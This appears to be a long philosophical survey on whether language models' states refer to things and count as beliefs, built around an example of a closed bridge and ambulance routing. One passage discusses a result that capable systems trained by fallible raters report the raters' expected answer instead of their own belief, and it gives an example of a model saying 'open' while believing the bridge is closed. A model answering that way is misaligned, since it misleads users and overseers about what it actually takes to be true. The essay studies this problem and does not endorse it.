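Models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the model as another link in the same kind of chain. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they acknowledge that a text-trained model depends entirely on such chains, which no animal does.

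The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate task in training is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that commercial models get from human ratings. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable, so it keeps the internal states that help produce them. Because success depended on how things were, those states acquire the function of tracking facts. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone might sometimes give states this function. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that encode the position and affect the moves they output. This is good evidence for games, where the position strictly determines which moves are legal,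 but what people write about a bridge depends much more loosely on the state of the bridge.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that tuning on human feedback matters so much, because it mostly adjusts a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. Earlier models without such tuning handled meaning in similar ways. Lederman and Mahowald also object that untuned models write text that seems meaningful. These objections are weaker than they might appear, because on a selection account a state can gain a function without changing, provided that training kept it for the right reason. An uncomfortable consequence is that two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states are about, because only one of them was trained on human ratings. There is also a practical difficulty, since raters can reward only what they take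 to be true. If they all consult the same old map of Tarnwick, the training will favour agreement with the map.

A model retrieves the notice about the bridge after its training is over, and no process has selected a state to carry news of this particular closure. On the selection account, that need not matter, because a function belongs to a kind of state rather than to each occurrence of it. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges that no ancestor ever saw. If training gave the model general states for taking in what a text reports and answering accurately, the activity that the notice causes could be about the closure immediately. In an early version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that worked examples in the context can also set a standard of accuracy, which holds only while the model is using them.

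Fine-tuning on documents about the closure produces a more lasting state, but it doesn't obviously have a better claim to be about the bridge. Training that only rewards predicting council minutes keeps whatever helps to predict them. The claim would be stronger if judges rewarded correct answers about the bridge. Knowledge editing is a stranger case, because an engineer calculates the change directly, without selection by trial and error. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that design choices may give artefacts their functions. The engineer's purpose could perhaps take the place of selection, so that the edited state would have the function the engineer intended.

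A camera on the riverbank would provide fresh information about the bridge, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. On their account, the pictures would help if training had rewarded the system for using them to get things right. In the blog post, they mention newer robot models whose training does link seeing and acting to success. They also ask whether the content in a system with search and memory belongs to the bare model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. The answer matters for a saved note about the Tarnwick closure, because the note exists only as a file between conversations.

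### Grounding borrowed from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also start from the model's dependence on human writers, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that people take the model's output to make. The model avoids hallucination when

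$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

so that it adds nothing that the sources don't support. If the council's notice is the only reliable source on the matter, a chatbot that answers "open" on the strength of an old guidebook is hallucinating. This is a test of support and not of truth. If the clerk put the wrong bridge in the notice, "closed" passes although it is false, while a lucky guess that the bridge was open would fail.

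The diagram of the two routes also has an arrow running directly from people to the world, which stands for experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model's route has no such arrow. It starts with a person's prompt and ends with a person's interpretation of the output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. Retrieval gives the model more of this content. A new notice from the council may well prevent a hallucination about the bridge, and they recommend better tools and checking for that purpose, but the notice is still a person's account of the bridge.

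Floridi and colleagues' diagram describes well how the model depends on people for content, but it can't establish that the model's own states are about nothing. They drew it on the assumption that the user does all the interpreting, and someone who rejected that assumption would draw a different diagram. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the content comes from people, but they think this explains how a model's states came to be about uranium without making them any less about uranium. Floridi and colleagues could reply with something like Shanahan's point about a shared life.

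In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes an intermediate position, that models may have a derivative kind of reference that reaches them through language. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can keep a word connected to a thing, but thinks that this leaves out how a model uses the connection. We can't inspect what other people have in mind when they mention Paris, so we judge that they mean the French capital because they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. By this standard, a model that distinguished the Tarnwick road bridge from a railway bridge beside it would have a better claim to refer to the road bridge than one that confused the two, even if both models had learned the name from the same documents. This standard is less demanding than the one Floridi and colleagues set, but researchers can check whether a model meets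 it.

### Whether meaning needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what an expression means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. They conclude that the models' outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it's a cricket bat. They think most people would call her statement false, even though her listeners could easily read it as a true statement about a cricket bat. If so, Sita's intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. Any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible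 languages, and even a common word like "boot" means footwear in Canada but may mean part of a car in Britain. Something has to settle which conventions a speaker is following, and they think only her intentions can. A clerk who wrote "The Tarnwick bridge is closed" would have meant either closed to cars or closed to everyone. If a model outputs the same sentence without any intention, then on their view nothing determines which of the two the sentence means.

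Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack the right intentions, partly on the grounds that a model trained on text has no information about the things words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this premise. A model may also contain something that settles an ambiguity. Schüle notes that models represent "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Such a difference could settle which of two senses "closed" has, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably say that it still isn't an intention.

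Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples favors retrieval over training. Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the original speaker's intention fixes the content of her report. They consider such cases rare, but a chatbot that finds the council's notice and reports its contents to a user is in much the same position. They could reply that Sita at least intends to pass on what the speaker meant. Even so, the chatbot has a particular clerk to defer to, whereas a model that answers from its weights draws on thousands of writers who may have used a word in different ways.

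Their argument also concerns outputs, and it doesn't carry over easily to internal states. An intention is an internal state that is about something. If every such state got its content from an earlier intention, there would be no first intention. Some states must therefore get their content in another way, as the edge-detecting cells seem to. So a model might have a state that is about the bridge even if the sentence it outputs is, strictly speaking, meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that such sentences are useful, and they accept that people can gain knowledge from them. Millière (2026) traces disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That seems true of this dispute, since neither side would have a reason to change its view if a new model gave better detours.

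### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is more like a library, which passes on what people have written, or like a librarian, who has a mind of her own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds a version of the library view and calls models a cultural technology, like the printing press. If she is right, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from text written by someone with beliefs, desires and intentions, as the words on a photocopied page do.

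It is harder to see how a sentence that nobody has written before could inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with two simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word still refers, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like a pattern the wind makes in sand. The second program takes a human sentence and replaces the name with another, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure the human author gave the original.

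According to Lederman and Mahowald, language models preserve what they call intelligibility, which demands more than correct grammar. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense, and models rarely write like that. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit its words from human text, and can also inherit whatever holds them together from the sense that text makes. Lederman and Mahowald count both the prompt and the training text as sources. If a chatbot combines the council's notice with a map and tells an ambulance driver to cross at Mill Lane, the library view can explain why the sentence is meaningful, even if nobody has written it before.

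New names are harder to explain as inheriting their reference from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about that person under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but probably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name had no earlier reference to inherit. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Here the things named are new too. They expected models to manage this, but did not test it systematically. An everyday version would be a system that plans a detour nobody has driven before, calls it the Heron route, and keeps using the name for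 that detour alone.

A defender of the library view has to find a human intention from which the new name could borrow its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

- People who rate answers might supply it, but a model without that training could probably invent names equally well.
- The makers might have intended the model's words to mean something. But then the same model would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless text if another team built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
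- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request, with no user behind it.
- The reader might supply the meaning. They find this the most promising option, but it has trouble explaining why a sentence written by the wind means nothing when a reader would understand it just as well.

The defender could also say that "the Heron route" is short for a description of the detour, whose words all inherited their meanings in the usual way. This is only a partial answer, because something must still make the name short for that description and no other. When a person coins a name, her decision settles which description it is short for.

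The librarian view has a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald then appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief or an intention if crediting it with one predicts its behaviour well enough. Anyone who gives this view some chance of being right should become more confident that models have such states. Let $A$ be the claim that the model has beliefs and intentions, $I$ interpretationism, and $E$ its success with new names. If $E$ does not change a person's confidence in $I$ itself, then

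$$P(A \mid E) = P(A \mid I, E)\,P(I) + P(A \mid \neg I, E)\,P(\neg I)$$

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. Before seeing the result, she puts the chance of $A$ at 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false, so 0.19 overall. If the result raises the 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves the 0.1 unchanged, her overall probability rises to 0.31. Someone certain that interpretationism is false would stay at 0.1. Lederman and Mahowald add that some other theories of mind would support a similar inference, so a person who isn't persuaded by the new names has to reject those theories as well.

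Even if we accept this argument, it is evidence that the model has attitudes of some kind, but not much evidence that it has any particular belief. If a system invents a name for a detour around a bridge, we have some reason to think it intends the name to stand for that detour, but hardly any reason to think it believes the bridge is closed.

### A state about the bridge that is not a belief

Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to claim that a model with grounded states understands anything or has any conception of truth. Their own example of a cell in the visual cortex shows why, since the cell represents an edge but nobody would say it believes there is one. Similarly, Luke could have written the same text message as a joke, and it would still have been about Peano.

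Suppose the Tarnwick ambulance service holds a drill while the bridge is open. The operator tells the route-planning system to assume the bridge is closed, and the system sends every ambulance the long way round. If the system can have states about the bridge at all, it has one during the drill. The bridge's name has the same history as it would if the bridge were really closed, and the state has the same content and produces the same detours. A human dispatcher in the drill would also plan around a closed bridge, but she would still believe it was open, and she would send an ambulance straight across if a real emergency interrupted the drill.

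## What separates believing something from storing it

A theory of belief has to explain how the dispatcher in the drill differs from one who believes that the Tarnwick bridge is closed, and why a notebook with "bridge closed" written in it has no beliefs. Some philosophers take belief to be a state inside the believer that plays a particular role, while others take it to be an overall pattern in what the believer says and does. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) calls the first kind of theory deep and the second shallow.

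### A stored state that does a belief's work

Deep theories, also known as representational theories, hold that believing the bridge is closed means having an internal state that represents it as closed and that the believer can draw on when reasoning and deciding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that such states are built like sentences, from parts that can recur. The part that stands for the bridge in "the bridge is closed" would also appear in "the bus crosses the bridge". On this view, an update produces a belief only if it creates a state of this kind, and good answers are just evidence that it has.

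*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers could identify a belief in a network. They would list what beliefs, desires and intentions each ordinarily do, find a state in the network that represents something, and call it a belief if it fits the list for beliefs but not the lists for desires or intentions. The paper argues that tools for examining networks can't do this reliably by themselves, so researchers also need evidence from behaviour.

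A state can represent something and guide behaviour without being a belief. Stephen Stich illustrated this in 1978 with grammar. An English speaker's brain presumably stores rules that shape every sentence she produces, though she couldn't state them. Suppose a linguist tells her that if a certain rule holds, then a famous theory of language is wrong. Her brain stores that rule, but she can't conclude that the theory is wrong, as she could if she believed the rule. Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. People have no conscious access to them, and they are cut off from most of a person's reasoning. Researchers can test a machine for isolation from reasoning much more easily than for consciousness.

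An engineer might edit a model's weights so that it answers "closed" when asked about the Tarnwick bridge by name. If the model still sends ambulances across the bridge and quotes the old bus times, the edited state is like the stored rule of grammar, since it affects one kind of output and little else. This isolation is a matter of degree. Even a resident who knows that the bridge is shut may drive up to the barrier out of habit. A single missed inference is therefore weak evidence that a model has merely stored the fact, and failure on most of the questions that depend on the fact is much stronger evidence.

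### A pattern of readiness

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel denies that belief depends on any particular inner state. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is just someone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever in the brain is responsible. Similarly, a woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, and to think less of a friend's taste if he wears them. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. If she wanted to put off a suitor, she might wear the dungarees because she finds them hideous.

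Schwitzgebel defends this view on practical grounds. He imagines that some people have the same dispositions as everyone else but a very different internal organisation, and that we invent the word "schmelief" for their states. Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would still want a word for what the two have in common, because we care about what they would do, feel and infer. We would soon use that word as we now use "belief". This argument is persuasive for everyday purposes, but less so for an engineer who has to predict how an updated model will handle an untested case, since the internal organisation may show where the pattern of dispositions will break down.

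His own account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at seeing traffic on a closed bridge. Something with no experiences at all would be a borderline believer at best. Because nobody can settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces a second notion, "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model would have this starred belief that the Tarnwick bridge is closed if:

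- it consistently says so when asked;
- it often says so when the closure is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies the closure or anything that plainly follows from it, and rarely claims not to know;
- it commonly combines the closure with its other starred beliefs to reach conclusions that matter to its answer;
- it goes on doing all this unless it meets evidence that the bridge is open.

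In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then worked through the sequence and reached the correct answer, cobalt. He declined to credit it with a starred belief about this, though he thought models of the time might well have one that Paris is the capital of France. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, but the case shows that a system can produce a true sentence without having the pattern.

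A belief has to persist. This counts against a model believing a notice that a bridge is closed when the notice is only in its context, because the model stops being ready to use that information when the conversation ends, without any evidence that the bridge has reopened. An edit to the weights might last for years and still not produce a belief, because a belief also requires the model to draw conclusions from the information.

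### The intentional stance and quasi-beliefs

The most influential shallow theory is Daniel Dennett's. As Frankish explains it, there are three ways to predict what something will do: apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that it will work as its makers intended (the design stance), or treat it as an agent (the intentional stance). Taking the intentional stance means attributing to the thing the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, then predicting that it will act rationally on them. A person playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, and knowing that it was designed to play well doesn't tell her its next move. She has to treat it as an agent and consider, for example, whether it wants to take her bishop. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

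Two rules make this view less generous than it sounds. We should take the intentional stance only when it lets us predict things that we can't feasibly predict from the other stances, and we should make the content of beliefs only as specific as those predictions require. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. But because it can't tell rooms from boilers, it believes only that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property, not that the room is too hot.

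Interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald used in their argument about new names, generalises this idea. The behaviour it has to explain includes what a system would do in situations that never arise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief, from a supplemented version that also requires background conditions. A defender of the supplemented version could say that a model is interpretable as a believer but still has no beliefs, because it doesn't meet one of those conditions.

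To see whether the stance works on a chatbot, Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, who married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It named the town, and answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. When he asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it answered Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married there. The test was informal, and on another trial the model answered Paris. But it shows that interpretationists count success in predicting answers to new questions as evidence of belief.

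Frankish credits chatbots with millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player of this game gives replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He argues that informing or warning someone would not satisfy any need a chatbot has. He credits people with richer desires because their talk fits with everything else they do. This argument is weaker for a system that dispatches ambulances, since its outputs also have to fit with what happens on the roads.

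In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses interpretation to define quasi-belief, without settling whether it is the right theory of belief. A system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether any quasi-belief is also a real belief. People who disagree about machine minds can then agree that a route planner quasi-believes the bridge is closed, and argue about what it will do next. Chalmers also holds that a consistent core is enough for a system to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it is too erratic on other subjects to have any about them.

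The notion may be too easy to satisfy. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. Dennett's rule of economy offers an answer. ELIZA followed a short script, so anyone who has read the script can predict its replies without mentioning desires, whereas nobody can predict a modern model's replies by reading its weights.

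*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises a different problem. Developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, so behaviour that looks like belief could be imitation, an explanation we don't have for animals. This should make us cautious when a model writes "I was so surprised to hear about the bridge", because people often write such things. Imitation is a less complete explanation when the model gives a correct detour around a newly closed bridge, because no earlier text contained that detour.

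### Accepting a claim without believing it

The dispatcher in the drill is using the closure as a premise, which philosophers call acceptance. L. Jonathan Cohen, in a 1992 book, described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of taking it as a premise. A lawyer can accept her client's innocence throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Michael Bratman, in the same year, emphasised that people can choose what to accept, and can reasonably accept different things in different contexts depending on what is at stake. They can't choose their beliefs like this, and their beliefs stay the same across contexts. Supposing something is a still weaker commitment, which may last only as long as an argument.

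Acceptance can guide action as well as talk. Frankish gives the example of a shopper who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it, concludes that she shouldn't eat the crackers, and so doesn't eat them. He counts such commitments as a second kind of belief, which depends on language and builds on the simpler kind that people share with other animals. He contrasts them with what Dennett called opinions. Dennett, for example, never forgot a line in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* saying that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. He would have bet on it in a quiz, but it played no other part in his life. Frankish thinks a chatbot's beliefs are more like opinions, because they guide only what it says.

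A language model that has just read a new fact may well be accepting it for the task at hand without believing it. Users ask models to write fiction, argue a case and work from premises everyone knows are false, and a useful model has to comply. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Fable 5 seem to require something like acceptance, since a model that should neither confirm nor deny a recent event may still have to help the user plan around it.

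The usual ways of finding out what a person thinks are of little help with a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that we can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one thing is true and a dollar if another is, and see which bet she takes. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it may not care about money. We can instead change the model's task and see whether the closure still affects what it does. If it has come to believe that the bridge is closed, the closure should also affect a tourist leaflet it writes that afternoon. If it is only assuming the closure for a drill, it should route ambulances over the bridge again as soon as the drill ends, even without new evidence that the bridge is open. Researchers can restart a model from the same state and try both tests, which they can't do with a human dispatcher.

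### Truth as the standard of success

In 1973, Bernard Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth, and that this is why nobody can decide to believe something just because it would be convenient. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues apply this idea to networks in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). If someone falsely believes she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen, whereas nothing would be wrong with merely imagining it. A state is therefore a belief only if being true is part of what it is supposed to do.

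Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text don't meet this requirement, even if we grant for the sake of argument that they represent the world. The states are supposed to help with prediction, so if an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world predicted the text best, a model that built that picture would be working properly. They think the states can acquire truth as a standard if raters reward truthful answers, if a camera makes the states responsive to what is in front of it, or if developers deliberately select true text for training, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

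Coelho Mollo and Millière also give ratings an important role, but they use them to explain how a state comes to be about the bridge. Hofweber and colleagues take that for granted and use ratings to explain how the state comes to be a belief. One could accept either explanation and reject the other.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply to sceptics by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet people track the truth about many things. If only the overall goal of the process counted, human beliefs would not aim at truth either. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that evolution kept some states because their accuracy helped. But training on text might keep some states for the same reason, so the distinction between models with and without further training looks less sharp than they suggest.

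They also concede that raters can be mistaken about what is true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat a system's beliefs as its own causal model of its surroundings, and call the system honest if it gives the answer that this model makes most likely. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can predict, any system capable enough to earn the best possible score will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. Even if the feedback contains no mistakes, no training method based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system.

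If the raters relied on their old map of Tarnwick, a capable system could work out from bus notices that the bridge is closed and still answer "open", because they rewarded that answer. It would be saying something it believes is false. Imperfect ratings therefore make a model's answers a poor guide to its beliefs, but they don't show that it has none.

### Standards for language models

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) based its measurements on a philosophical account of belief by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, who wanted one that would also fit animals. Their account requires states that have some internal structure and can combine with goals and other information. The believer should also be sensitive to new information, sort new beliefs into categories, and show some logical consistency. Hase and colleagues changed a model's answer to a statement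 such as "A viper is a vertebrate", then checked whether its answers to rewordings and to "A viper has a brain" changed to match. Its answer to "A viper is venomous" should have stayed the same. The models had only about 100 million weights and gave consistent answers to rewordings less than 70% of the time. Those scores are now out of date, but engineers still judge edits in much the same way.

Beliefs also vary in strength, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure this in a model. Ask it "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, $as(p)$, and of all the ways it might disagree, $ds(p)$. Its degree of belief, or credence, in $p$ is

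$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

which leaves out evasive replies. If a model gives probability 0.6 to agreeing that the bridge is closed, 0.15 to disagreeing and 0.25 to avoiding the question, its credence in the closure is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. They say that this measures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it would fail for a model that lies.

Suppose the same model gets a credence of 0.8 when asked whether the bridge is closed and 0.4 when asked whether it is open. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences like this one, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out. One way to measure accuracy is to score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower totals are better. If the bridge is closed, 0.8 and 0.4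 score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and if it is open they score 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98. They do better in both cases, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such norms of coherence apply to models that developers have tuned for truthfulness, but not to models that only predict text. People's beliefs ought to be consistent because the world is, but text on the internet is contradictory, and a model that reproduced those contradictions would be predicting it correctly. This also makes failures hard to diagnose, because a tuned model that contradicts itself about the bridge may be irrational, or it may have learned accurately from contradictory text.

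Hofweber and colleagues treat knowledge editing and fine-tuning as changes that happen to a model from outside, so the question of whether the model changed its belief rationally doesn't arise. Once the change has happened, the norms of coherence apply again. An edited model that says the bridge is closed ought not to say that the bus still crosses it. They also doubt that language models yet have anything that counts as evidence, partly because the models don't perceive. That standard seems too strict for retrieval. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence from both perception and what others tell them, and having a council notice in the context is very much like being told.

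Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the network, because text alone reveals little. They ask whether the model internally marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They set four conditions for belief, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given what the model has read, since researchers control its text and could trick it into believing almost anything. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. A model can meet this condition and still hold a false belief because of a forged notice about the bridge, since the condition applies to the marks as a whole. But accuracy isn't enough, because the marks might track something that usually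 goes with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires a model's marks of truth to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way in every subject. To meet this requirement after an update, the model must mark "the Tarnwick bridge is closed", which it has just read, in the same way as "Paris is in France", which it learned in training.

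The condition of use requires the marks to affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers push its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark. Likewise, pushing the mark for the bridge closure towards false should make the model route the ambulance over the bridge again.

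None of the four conditions requires a model to respond well to evidence over time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the idea and leave it open, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality demands it. A model could therefore meet all four today and keep marking the bridge as closed long after the council announced its reopening. Schwitzgebel's last condition and Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to update would both count against that model.

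### The bridge under each account

The table applies the accounts to four systems. The first reads the council's notice and detours on every trip until the council announces that the bridge has reopened. The others are the edited model, the planner in the drill, and a model that was trained only to predict text but detours as reliably as the first system.

| Account | Reads the notice and detours | Says "closed" after an edit but routes across | Assumes the closure for a drill | Only predicts text but detours reliably |
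|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Belief, if a suitable inner state drives the detours | Storage | Acceptance | Belief, if a suitable inner state drives the detours |
| Dispositional, without experience | Belief, while the notice is available | Mostly storage | Acceptance | Belief, while the notice is available |
| Interpretationist | Belief | Storage, or a belief about what to say | Acceptance | Belief |
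| Truth as the standard (Hofweber and colleagues) | Belief, if tuned for truthfulness | Possibly an incoherent belief | Acceptance | No belief |
| Four conditions (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Belief-like, if its truth marks drive the detours | Storage, because it fails on use | Acceptance, if it still marks the bridge as open | Belief-like, if its truth marks drive the detours |

The accounts mostly agree about the first system and the drill, but they disagree about the edited model, which says the bridge is closed and still routes ambulances across it. Hofweber and colleagues judge belief by what a model's state is supposed to do, so on their view the edited model may have the belief and be irrational. On the other accounts, belief depends on what the state actually does, so the same behaviour is a reason to deny that the model has the belief. The model that only predicts text behaves as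 well as the first system, which favours belief on these other accounts. But nothing in its training made truth the standard for its states, which counts against belief on Hofweber and colleagues' view.

### Criteria that require contact with the world

A model can draw inferences freely from the closure and keep its answers coherent without any contact with the river. It can also mark truth uniformly while reading only text. Testing its accuracy requires comparing those marks with the facts, but the researcher can do that instead of the model. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly set aside the question of what a model's words refer to, so a sceptic about grounding could still object to a model that met all their conditions.

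A system can respond to evidence about the bridge only if news of it can reach the system. A council notice can carry that news, unless evidence must come through the system's own senses. Other criteria are stricter. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief required a readiness for bodily action in a shared world, a robot might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could. He imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Somebody moves them while it is away, and at pill time it rolls to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. It would be natural to say that the robot thought they were still there. Shanahan's example of going to see whether a pot is full involves the same kind of contact with the world.

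Interpretationism doesn't require contact with the world for belief, but contact affects which beliefs we can ascribe, as the thermostat shows. Frankish considers whether ChatGPT believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" was a good one to use in the chat game. He suspects that the two descriptions predict the same answers, and he may be right about a system that deals only in text. But the predictions can differ once the system has a camera on the riverbank. If the camera shows traffic crossing while the council's page still says "closed", a system with beliefs about the bridge should start sending ambulances across it.

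## Reading belief from a model's internal activity

Watching a system send every ambulance around the Tarnwick bridge doesn't settle whether anything inside it marks the closure as true. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief depend on such a mark, and representational theories require some inner state that causes the detours. Researchers look for these states with probes, which sort a network's internal activity into categories such as true and false, and lenses, which translate it into words. Both provide evidence mainly about whether a model takes a claim to be true, not about whether its states are about a bridge.

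### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each token it has a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates in turn. Information flows only forward through the text, so the activations at the last token can reflect the whole sentence. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs hundreds or thousands of statements through the model, each labelled true or false. For each one, she records the activations $h$ at the last token in one chosen layer. She then fits a simple classifier:

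$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises $p$.

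Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose fitting gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If "Paris is in France" produces $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and the score is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If "Paris is in Japan" produces $(0.2, 1.4)$, the sum is $-1.5$ and the score is 0.18. "The Tarnwick bridge is closed" might produce $(1.0, 0.9)$ and score 0.65.

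A probe can do well on its training statements by using any feature that happens to correlate with truth there. The important test therefore uses statements on another topic or in another grammatical form. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

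### Turning activity into words

A language model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early, to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

where $W_U$ does the conversion, norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words. It assumes that middle layers encode information in the same way as the last one, which is often wrong, so readings from early layers are unreliable. The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting an adjustment for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output. The drawback is that it tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the steps on the way.

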